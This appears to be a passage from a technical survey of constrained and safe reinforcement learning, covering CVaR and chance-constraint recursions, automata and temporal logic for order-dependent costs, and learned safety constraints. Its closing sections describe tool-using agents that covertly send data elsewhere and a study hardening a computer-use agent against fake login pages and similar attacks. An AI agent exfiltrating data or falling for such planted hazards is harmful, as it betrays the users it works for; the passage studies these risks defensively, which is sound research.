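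The CVaR here is the average over the lowest rewards, so a higher value is better. The risk level is 0.5, so the average covers the worst half of all runs. Each run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability.

| State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | risky | −50 with probability 0.4, 100 with probability 0.6 |
| 1 | safe | 0 |
| 2 | only one | 10 |

With the safe action, the worst half consists of the runs that start in state 1, and the CVaR is 0. With the risky action, 20% of all runs end at −50. The other 30% needed to make up the worst half end at 10, so the CVaR is $(0.2 \cdot (-50) + 0.3 \cdot 10)/0.5 = -14$. Randomising between the two doesn't help, so the best possible CVaR is 0.

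The recursion describes the worst half by the share $\zeta$ of it that comes from state 1. Half of all runs start there, so the worst half then contains a fraction $\zeta$ of the runs from state 1 and a fraction $1 - \zeta$ of those from state 2. For a fixed policy, the CVaR is

$$\min_{0 \le \zeta \le 1} \Big[ \zeta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\zeta(\text{state 1}) + (1-\zeta)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\zeta}(\text{state 2}) \Big].$$

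The minimum picks out the share that really gives the worst half. The table shows the value in brackets for both actions.

| Share $\zeta$ | Risky | Safe | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The lowest value is −14 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one, which agrees with the direct calculation. The formula is therefore correct for evaluating a policy. To find the best policy, the planner should take these minima first and then choose the action with the higher one:

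$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\zeta}\, [\,\cdots] = 0.$$

But a recursion has to choose the best action in state 1 for every risk level before it combines the two states. It takes the maximum first, as in the last column of the table, and then the minimum:

$$\min_{\zeta} \max_{\pi}\, [\,\cdots] = 4.$$

No policy has a CVaR of 4. The recursion lets the agent play safe when $\zeta$ is below 0.6 and take the risk when it is above, but $\zeta$ depends on the policy, and the agent doesn't observe it before acting. A finer grid doesn't help, since the recursion gives 4 even when it evaluates every level exactly.

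The policy can be wrong as well as the value. At $\zeta = 0.6$, both actions have a CVaR of 0 in state 1, so the planner may pick either. If it picks the risky action, the true CVaR is −14.

Hau and colleagues trace the method to a 2015 paper by Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone, which assumed that the maximum and the minimum could be swapped. Later work adopted the method, including work on motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues suspect that the error went unnoticed because the recursion is correct for evaluation. Their example has a single time step, so neither the length of the run nor discounting causes the error.

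### Why quantiles escape

A planner can safely add a risk level to the state if it wants to optimise a quantile. The level is then a share of failures that the planner may hand out, like the allotted budgets for expected cost. If at most a fraction $\delta$ of runs may exceed some cost level, the planner can permit a fraction $\delta(s')$ of failures from each next state, as long as

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \delta(s') \le \delta.$$

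In the earlier example with a coin toss and a gamble, the planner starts with $\delta = 0.1$. It can give 0 to the state where the cost is always 0, and 0.2 to the state with the choice. Up to 20% of the runs that reach the second state may then fail, so the planner accepts the gamble, which has a 15% chance of a cost of 5, and finds the correct quantile of 0.

Here the planner chooses both the shares and the actions to improve the result, and two maxima, or two minima, can always be taken in either order. For the CVaR, by contrast, the shares describe the worst runs, so they are chosen to make the result worse. Hau and colleagues prove that the quantile recursion is correct for both evaluation and optimisation. They also correct an earlier version that treated ties wrongly. Ties matter because a quantile may not be unique. For example, if a fair coin toss gives 0 or 1, every number from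 0 to 1 is a median.

The *entropic value-at-risk* (EVaR) is a more cautious relative of the CVaR. A risk-level recursion for it fails even for a fixed policy, as Hau and colleagues show. But for a total reward $R$ it has another form,

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{\beta > 0} \Big[ -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big] + \frac{\log \alpha}{\beta} \Big],$$

in which the first term is an exponential utility. A planner can therefore solve an ordinary exponential problem for each $\beta$ and keep the best result. This again combines two maxima, so no gap arises.

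### Storing the accumulated total

The same idea rescues the CVaR. Its other definition, written for rewards, is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_z \Big[ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(z - R)^+\big] \Big].$$

For a fixed level $z$, the planner only has to minimise the average shortfall below $z$. The shortfall depends on the total reward, so the planner includes the reward collected so far in the state, applies the shortfall as a penalty at the last step and works backwards as usual. It then searches for the best $z$. Hau and colleagues point out that their counterexample doesn't affect this approach, which Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011.

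In the counterexample, $z = 10$ gives the correct values, $10 - 2 \cdot 5 = 0$ for the safe action and $10 - 2 \cdot 12 = -14$ for the risky one. At $z = 100$ the risky action looks better, at $-50$ compared with $-90$ for the safe action, but both values are below 0, so the search over $z$ discards them.

The running total can take many values, and the planner has to solve the enlarged problem for many levels $z$. For these reasons, Marthe and colleagues say that such methods need much more computation in practice. The risk level attracted researchers because it always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the total has no such natural range.

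For each fixed level, a *limit* on the CVaR of a cost becomes a limit on an expected cost that depends on the final total, so the planner still has to coordinate different branches. In the corridors, the average cost over the worst half of runs is $y + z$ when this sum is at most 1, where $z$ is again the probability of a short cut in Z. A CVaR limit of 0.5 therefore permits the same policies as an expected budget of 0.25, and the best reward is 0.75.

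### The union bound

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the *union bound*. For a chance constraint on unsafe states, this gives

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\text{some } s_h \text{ is unsafe}\big] \le \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_h \text{ is unsafe}\big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{number of unsafe steps}\big].$$

A designer can therefore replace the chance constraint with a limit of the same size on the expected number of unsafe steps. Any policy that meets this limit also meets the chance constraint, provided that the count isn't discounted. According to Wachi and colleagues, most work avoids solving the chance constraint directly, and Ono and colleagues used this replacement in 2015 for robotic space exploration.

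The bound is close when unsafe steps are rare and scattered. If each of 100 steps is unsafe with probability 0.001, independently of the others, the bound is 0.1 and the true probability of at least one unsafe step is about 0.095. The bound can be loose when unsafe steps come in clusters. Suppose a robot slips into a ditch with probability 0.05 and then needs 20 steps to climb out. The expected number of unsafe steps is 1, so the bound is 1, although the true probability is only 0.05. To meet a 5% limit using this bound, the robot would have to reduce its risk of slipping to 0.25%.

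Adding one variable to the state, to record whether the run has already entered an unsafe state, removes this loss. The planner can then assign a cost of 1 to the first entry and 0 to any later ones, so the expected cost equals the probability that the run enters an unsafe state.

### Chance constraints on a total cost

When the chance constraint concerns a budget, the variable to add is the running total. McMahan charges a cost of 1 at the last step if the total exceeds $B$, and 0 otherwise. The average of this new cost is the probability of exceeding the budget, so the constraint becomes an expected budget of $\delta$. (For the anytime version, McMahan charges 1 at every step that ends above the budget. This counts steps instead of runs, and so overstates the probability in the same way as the union bound. Charging only the first such step avoids the problem.)

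Suppose at most 10% of the delivery robot's runs may exceed its budget of 2. The robot can still take the ramp, with its reward of 10, after every dry yard. Half of all runs cross a muddy yard, after which the ramp always exceeds the budget. There the robot may now take it with probability 0.2, and otherwise follows the level path for a reward of 4. The average reward is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12\,(0.2 \cdot 10 + 0.8 \cdot 4) = 7.6,$$

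compared with 7 if every run must stay within the budget.

The robot needs two kinds of information to decide this at the junction. The running total shows whether the ramp would exceed the budget. The allotted share of failures, 0 after a dry yard and 0.2 after a muddy one, limits how often the robot may exceed it. The running total depends only on the past, but the right share depends on what the policy risks in other branches. A multiplier can replace the share. With a penalty of 6 per unit of failure probability, the ramp and the level path are equally good after a muddy yard.

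The new cost also gives the planner no reason to limit further excess once a run has exceeded its budget for good, because a larger excess doesn't change the probability of failure. If the delivery robot passed another ramp after that point, it would always take it. A CVaR limit has less of this flaw, because larger excesses raise the average cost over the worst runs.

### Inapproximable or approximable?

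After adding the running total to the state, a planner can find the best randomised policy with a linear program, but this is difficult because the number of possible totals can double with every step. Even with a single chance constraint, finding any policy that meets the limit is NP-hard.

In the 2024 paper *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan called chance constraints "provably inapproximable", citing earlier work by Xu and Mannor. A year later, McMahan presented the first polynomial-time approximation for them. The two claims are compatible because the 2024 paper allows no violation of the limit, so any approximation algorithm that meets this requirement would also have to solve the NP-hard problem of finding a feasible policy.

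The 2025 result allows a small overrun, which for a chance constraint applies to both the budget and the probability:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h > B + \varepsilon\Big] \le \delta + \varepsilon.$$

The method rounds the running totals so that the planner handles far fewer distinct values, then applies the algorithm that allots budgets to the next states. The costs must not be too large relative to the size of the problem.

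The guarantee is more useful the smaller $\varepsilon$ is relative to the permitted probability. If at most 1% of runs may exceed the budget, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ raises the limit to 2%, so a strict limit needs a much smaller $\varepsilon$. But the number of rounded totals grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For 10 steps, 10 states, costs between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, McMahan's estimate for the enlarged problem is on the order of 10,000 states. The bound on the running time grows with the sixth power of this number, and with two actions it comes to about $2 \cdot 10^{34}$ operations. The result therefore shows that a polynomial-time approximation exists, but it doesn't yet guarantee a practical method for even a very small problem.

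## Costs that depend on the order of events

A hospital robot moves between an isolation room, a disinfection station and a ward. All three open onto the same corridor, so the robot passes through it on every trip. Entering the ward is harmful only if the robot has been in the isolation room and has not visited the station since.

Suppose the robot is in the corridor and must stay out of the ward after leaving the isolation room, unless it has since visited the station. The state and the action are the same whether or not it has visited the station, so a cost function $c(s,a)$ gives both trips into the ward the same cost. It therefore has to forbid the harmless trip or permit the harmful one. Discounting doesn't fix this, because it weights the cost by when the robot enters the ward, not by where it has been.

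A policy that depends only on the current room has the same problem. If the robot sometimes goes from the corridor to the isolation room and sometimes to the ward, then on some runs it will go straight from one to the other. To keep every run safe, the robot has to avoid one of the two rooms entirely.

### A memory with two states

The robot doesn't need its whole history. It only needs to know whether it is contaminated, and a *finite automaton* can keep track of that. This is a device with a fixed number of memory states that moves from one to another as events occur:

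$$\text{clean} \xrightarrow{\ \text{isolation room}\ } \text{contaminated} \xrightarrow{\ \text{station}\ } \text{clean}$$

The table gives the new memory state for each room the robot may enter.

| Memory | Isolation room | Station | Corridor | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | contaminated | clean | clean | clean, cost 0 |
| contaminated | contaminated | clean | contaminated | contaminated, cost 1 |

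The planner then uses pairs $(s,u)$ of a room and a memory state. If $\delta(u,s')$ is the table's entry for memory $u$ and new room $s'$, the pairs move according to

$$P\big((s',u') \mid (s,u),\, a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta(u,s'), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This larger process is the *product* of the MDP and the automaton. Its cost is Markov again. For example, going to the ward costs 1 from the pair (corridor, contaminated) and 0 from (corridor, clean). The remaining budget is the same kind of memory, except that it stores a number.

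Four places and two memory states make eight pairs. The robot can never be clean in the isolation room or contaminated at the station, which leaves six. If no run may break the rule, the planner also removes the pair (ward, contaminated), and five remain. It has to delete only one action, going from the corridor to the ward while contaminated. Ordinary dynamic programming then finds the best policy.

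The automaton records the history that the original state leaves out, but it doesn't coordinate choices across different branches. If the hospital allows an average of 0.1 contaminated entries per shift for emergencies, the planner still has to decide which emergencies should use that budget, as with any constraint on an expected cost.

Researchers often use the same construction for rewards. A *reward machine* is an automaton that outputs rewards as it changes state, and *Reward Machines* (2020) points out that any reinforcement learning algorithm can run on the product. However, the larger state space can slow learning. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024), the total reward lost by a standard algorithm grows at least with the square root of the number of memory states, so 1,024 memory states would multiply this bound by 32. An algorithm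 that is given the machine can avoid this increase by applying what the robot learns about movement in one memory state to all the others, since the corridor leads to the same rooms whether or not the robot is contaminated.

### Automata in deep reinforcement learning

Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, build the cost from three parts. A translation function turns each step into a symbol from a small alphabet, such as "left" or "right". An automaton reads each symbol and updates its state, and a cost function assigns a number to each automaton state. The agent observes the automaton's state along with the environment's state.

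One of their rules forbids dithering, which means moving left, right, left, right in a row, or the reverse. Eight memory states are enough to detect this. One stands for no pattern, six for alternating sequences of one, two or three moves ending in left or right, and one for a violation.

When the rule is absolute, the algorithm first tests the agent's chosen action on the automaton and switches to the next best action if the first would violate the rule. This is a form of shielding that looks one step ahead. It works for dithering because the agent can always make a different move. It would fail if the hospital's isolation room had only one exit, a one-way door into the ward, because the robot would discover the problem only when it had to leave. Quint and colleagues note that handling such cases requires knowing how the process moves. The planner needs the same knowledge to build a viable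 set in the product.

If some violations are acceptable, the agent normally receives a cost only when one occurs. To give it earlier feedback, Quint and colleagues add a charge for moving closer to a violation and refund it when the agent backs away. They measure closeness by

$$\Phi(u) = \left(\tfrac12\right)^{T(u)/T_0},$$

where $T(u)$ is the average number of steps from memory state $u$ to the next violation, and $T_0$ is the length of a run divided by the permitted number of violations. With 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, $T_0$ is 40. A memory state that precedes a violation by 40 steps on average then has a closeness of 0.5, and one that precedes it by 80 steps has 0.25.

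Quint and colleagues tested the added memory on 12 Safety Gym tasks with PPO-Lagrangian. The agents that observed the automaton's state had fewer violations on nine tasks and earned more reward on seven. But the rule in these tasks only forbids touching a hazard, so its cost depends on the present state. The automaton's state encodes the distance to the nearest hazard, and the improvement shows that this summary helps a neural network learn. These experiments don't show whether the method handles rules about the order of events, although Quint and colleagues also define such rules for other environments.

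Automata can also restrict sequences of actions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022) use an automaton to disable some actions in every state so that the agent can't complete a forbidden sequence. They use a reward machine for rules about states.

### Writing the rules in temporal logic

Drawing an automaton by hand becomes tedious for complicated rules. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) lets a designer write the rule as a formula, which software can translate into an automaton. Besides "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "not" ($\neg$), it has four operators for time: $\mathsf{X}$ (at the next step), $\mathsf{G}$ (always), $\mathsf{F}$ (eventually) and $\mathsf{U}$ (until). The rule for the ward is

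$$\mathsf{G}\Big(\text{isolation} \rightarrow \big[(\neg\,\text{ward}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{station}) \,\vee\, \mathsf{G}\,\neg\,\text{ward}\big]\Big).$$

Whenever the robot is in the isolation room, it must from then on stay out of the ward, either until it reaches the station or forever. The second option is necessary because "until" requires the robot to eventually reach the station. Without that option, a robot that left the isolation room and parked in the corridor forever would break the rule.

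*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses a standard classification of formulas, based on whether a finite part of a run can show that a formula is satisfied or violated.

| Rule | Formula | What a finite part of the run can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the corridor now and at the next step | $\text{corridor} \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\text{corridor}$ | compliance or violation, within two steps |
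| Never enter the ward | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\,\text{ward}$ | violation only |
| Visit the station at some point | $\mathsf{F}\,\text{station}$ | compliance only |
| Keep returning to the charger | $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{charger}$ | neither |

The rule about contaminated robots is the same type as "never enter the ward", because any violation happens at a definite step. The planner can give that step a cost of 1 in the product, so every numerical constraint in this comparison applies to the rule. Wachi and colleagues leave temporal logic out of their theoretical comparison because their framework covers numerical constraints, but for rules of this type the two differ only in notation.

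No single step violates the rule "keep returning to the charger", so checking it requires an automaton that accepts or rejects infinite runs. A *Büchi automaton*, for example, accepts a run that passes through certain marked states infinitely often.

### Why endless rules resist discounting

Suppose a robot has to keep returning to its charger, and the designer gives it a discounted reward of 1 for each visit. On route A it is at the charger at every step, but after each step it breaks down for good with probability $p$. On route B it visits the charger at every second step and never breaks down. The discounted rewards are

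$$\text{A:}\ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (1-p)^t = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}, \qquad \text{B:}\ \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{2k} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Route A has the higher reward whenever $p < 1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.005$, it earns about 67 and route B about 50. But a robot on route A eventually breaks down and violates the rule with probability 1, while a robot on route B always satisfies it. Raising $\gamma$ helps only if the designer knows how small $p$ can be, because for every discount factor below 1, some breakdown probability leads to the wrong choice.

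The long-run average gives the right answer here, 0 for A and 1/2 for B, but it doesn't remove the need for memory. Suppose the hospital robot must visit the isolation room and the ward infinitely often and never enter the ward contaminated. It can do this on every run by visiting the station in between. But if the reward depends only on the current room and action, some optimal policy takes one fixed action in each room. From the corridor, this policy always goes to the same room, so it fails the task even though it maximises the reward. The same argument applies to discounted rewards.

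*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that rewards without memory can't express all such rules as long-run averages, but that reward machines can do so for every *ω-regular* rule, including everything LTL can express. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) develops a learning algorithm on the same principle for tasks without a natural end.

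Other methods keep discounting but adapt it. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that uses two discount factors, depending on the state of the product. Yang and colleagues point out that several methods replace the original rule with a relaxed one that matches it only in a limit the algorithm can't reach.

### Rules that a finite amount of data can't settle

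An endless rule can be impossible to learn reliably even when a planner with a known model could enforce it. Yang and colleagues show this with two processes. In each, one action leads to a good state with a small probability $p$ and otherwise changes nothing, while the other leads to a bad state with the same probability. The processes differ only in which action does which, and the agent must find out by trying them.

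After $N$ attempts, the chance of having seen either outcome is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p$ equal to one in a million and 10,000 attempts, that is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the agent can only guess which action is right, and if it guesses wrong and repeats the action forever, it eventually reaches the bad state with probability 1. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of attempts is enough for every process. This problem affects both "eventually reach the good state" and "never reach the bad state". Yang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after finitely many samples only for formulas whose truth can be determined within a fixed number of steps.

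The problem is much easier when every run ends after a set number of steps. If each run lasts 1,000 steps, the wrong action leads to harm in only about 0.1% of runs, so the agent loses little by guessing. Discounting has a similar effect, because harm that usually comes after a million steps hardly counts. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) builds discounting into the logic. Small errors in the transition probabilities then have only small effects, and an algorithm with finite memory can learn a nearly optimal policy. But the designer has to accept a rule that gives late violations less weight.

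### How much memory a rule needs

Ten independent yes-or-no rules like the one for the ward can require $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ memory states, which turns the hospital's four places into 4,096 pairs of place and memory state. Rules about time windows are more demanding. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* tests a rule that an agent may spend at most three of any 20 steps (15%) outside a safe zone. An automaton that stores which of the last 19 steps were outside, with at most three allowed, needs 1,160 memory states plus one for a violation, though a careful designer could merge some of these. In another task, the average speed over the last 50 steps must stay below a limit. No finite automaton can check this rule exactly, because speeds are real numbers.

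Some rules need unbounded memory even when the events are simple. For example, if the robot must never leave more instruments in the ward than it has taken out of the store, it has to keep a count that can grow without limit in an endless run. Quint and colleagues say their framework extends to pushdown automata, which have a stack that can serve as a counter, but the product then has infinitely many states. If the run has only $H$ steps and the robot carries at most one instrument per step, the count has at most $H+1$ values, and backward induction works as usual.

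### Learning a rule from labelled runs

A designer may not know the rule but may still recognise a bad run. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* trains a neural network on runs with a single label, safe or unsafe. The network reads a run one step at a time and keeps a vector $h_t$ that summarises the past, much as the automaton's memory does. At each step it outputs the logarithm of a probability, and the sum is the score of the run:

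$$\log P(\text{run is safe}) = \sum_{t} \log P_t(\text{safe} \mid s_t, h_t, a_t).$$

If each of 100 steps contributes −0.0005, the sum is −0.05 and the estimated probability that the run is safe is 95%. Adding a single contribution of −4 reduces this to under 2%, so one harmful step is enough for the run to be classified as unsafe. Training on labels for whole runs therefore requires the network to learn how much each step contributes to making a run unsafe.

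The negative of each contribution is a cost that depends only on $s_t$, $h_t$ and $a_t$, and a planner can add up such costs recursively. The designer requires that a share $d$ of runs be safe. Because the average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average, it is enough to meet an expected budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \log P_t\Big] \le -\log d.$$

For $d = 0.9$, the budget is about 0.105. This replacement can be much stricter than the original requirement. If the network scores every safe run 0 and every unsafe run −7, only 1.5% of runs can be unsafe, instead of 10%.

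The experiments cover nine simulated control tasks. For each task, an agent that ignored safety generated about 400,000 runs, and a script labelled them. The network classified 97–99% of runs correctly. The learning algorithm, which adjusts a multiplier during training, converged to safe policies with good rewards. Policies without access to $h_t$ did worse on three tasks but decently on most of the others, probably because the present state often contains clues about the past. A version that adjusted the multiplier using the original requirement instead of the stricter budget missed the 90% target on every task the paper plots in its main results.

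At 10 seconds per run, a person would take over 1,100 hours to label 400,000 runs. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) reduces the number of labels needed by collecting them mainly where the network's estimates are most uncertain. It also allows labels for the first part of a run, which help to locate the violation. If a run is still safe at step 20 but not at step 40, the violation happened in between. On the eight tasks with detailed results, the method needed about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs on average. It kept the average cost below the limit of 25 on all eight, without being given either the cost or the limit. A simpler network with the same information exceeded the limit on five tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true cost, exceeded it slightly on three. But on two of the walking tasks, the method's reward was about a fifth lower than PPO-Lagrangian's.

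In these tests, a run counted as unsafe when its total cost exceeded 25, so the network had to learn a running total rather than a rule about the order of events. Low and colleagues also assume that no later action can undo a violation. That assumption fits the rule for the ward but not "visit the station at some point", which a robot can satisfy late in the run.

Labels for whole runs may fit several rules equally well. Suppose the robot went from the isolation room to the ward without visiting the station in every unsafe run, and didn't enter the isolation room in any safe run. A network could then learn that the isolation room itself is harmful. To correct this, the data would need to include safe runs in which the robot visited the station between the isolation room and the ward. Low and colleagues therefore describe their learned costs as useful substitutes, not as the true costs behind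 the labels.

Some recent methods that learn from fixed collections of runs also lack memory. *SafeMIL* (2025) and *OSIL* (2026) use runs that a designer has marked as undesirable, and *OSIL* assigns its learned cost to pairs of states and actions. If 5% of the ward entries in the data are harmful and the state doesn't record contamination, the best such cost is 0.05 for every entry. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) starts from records of when a safety monitor stopped a run. The monitor stops the run when the robot enters the ward, but the robot's mistake was to pass the station without going in. The method therefore spreads the stop label over earlier steps before it trains a policy.

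### When the state already contains the whole history

A language model generates each *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. If the state is that whole text, each new token simply extends it, so the Markov property holds trivially. Every rule about the order of events then becomes an ordinary cost on states and actions, without an automaton.

Such states almost never repeat. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. A planner can't list them, and a learner can't estimate the cost of a state by returning to it. The learner has to rely on a network that generalises from similar texts, so the safety of the policy depends on the network's accuracy. For example, suppose one run in 1,000 is unsafe and a classifier correctly labels 98% of both safe and unsafe runs. Only about 5% of the runs it flags are then unsafe, and it misses one unsafe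 run in 50. An automaton for a known rule makes no such errors if it receives the right events.

The problem is pressing for language models that use tools. *TRACE* (2026) points out that an intermediate step, such as secretly sending data elsewhere, can make a run unsafe even if the final answer looks harmless. *ATBench* (2026) provides complete runs of tool-using agents, each labeled safe or unsafe as a whole, to test how well other models can judge them.

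In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) use verdicts on whole runs to train an agent that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They add hazards such as fake login pages to ordinary tasks. A program checks for harm after every step, because an agent could trigger a hazard and then restore the screen to its earlier state. One harmful step makes the whole run count as unsafe. From 914 tasks with hazards, they kept 460 runs in which the agent recognised the danger and completed the task safely. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on these runs, plus 2,199 successful runs of ordinary tasks and 81 examples of refusing. Reinforcement learning then improved its success on ordinary tasks.

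| Training | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary runs only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary runs and safe runs with hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| All three types of example | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Most of the safety improvement came from the 81 refusals, not from the runs that passed the step-by-step check. The measure of avoided attacks also counts refusals and accidental failures, so it doesn't show how often the agent found a safe way to finish. Kang and colleagues use the verdicts only to select training examples. The reinforcement learning stage has no safety constraint, and more than a third of the attacks still succeed after it.

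Their agent also doesn't see its full history. It keeps a list of all its past actions but, to save computation, only the last five turns in detail and at most three screenshots. If a warning appeared on the screen ten steps ago and the agent's actions left no trace of it, two histories that require different actions can again look the same. A separate record of whether the warning has appeared would let the agent tell them apart, as the two-state memory does for the hospital robot.
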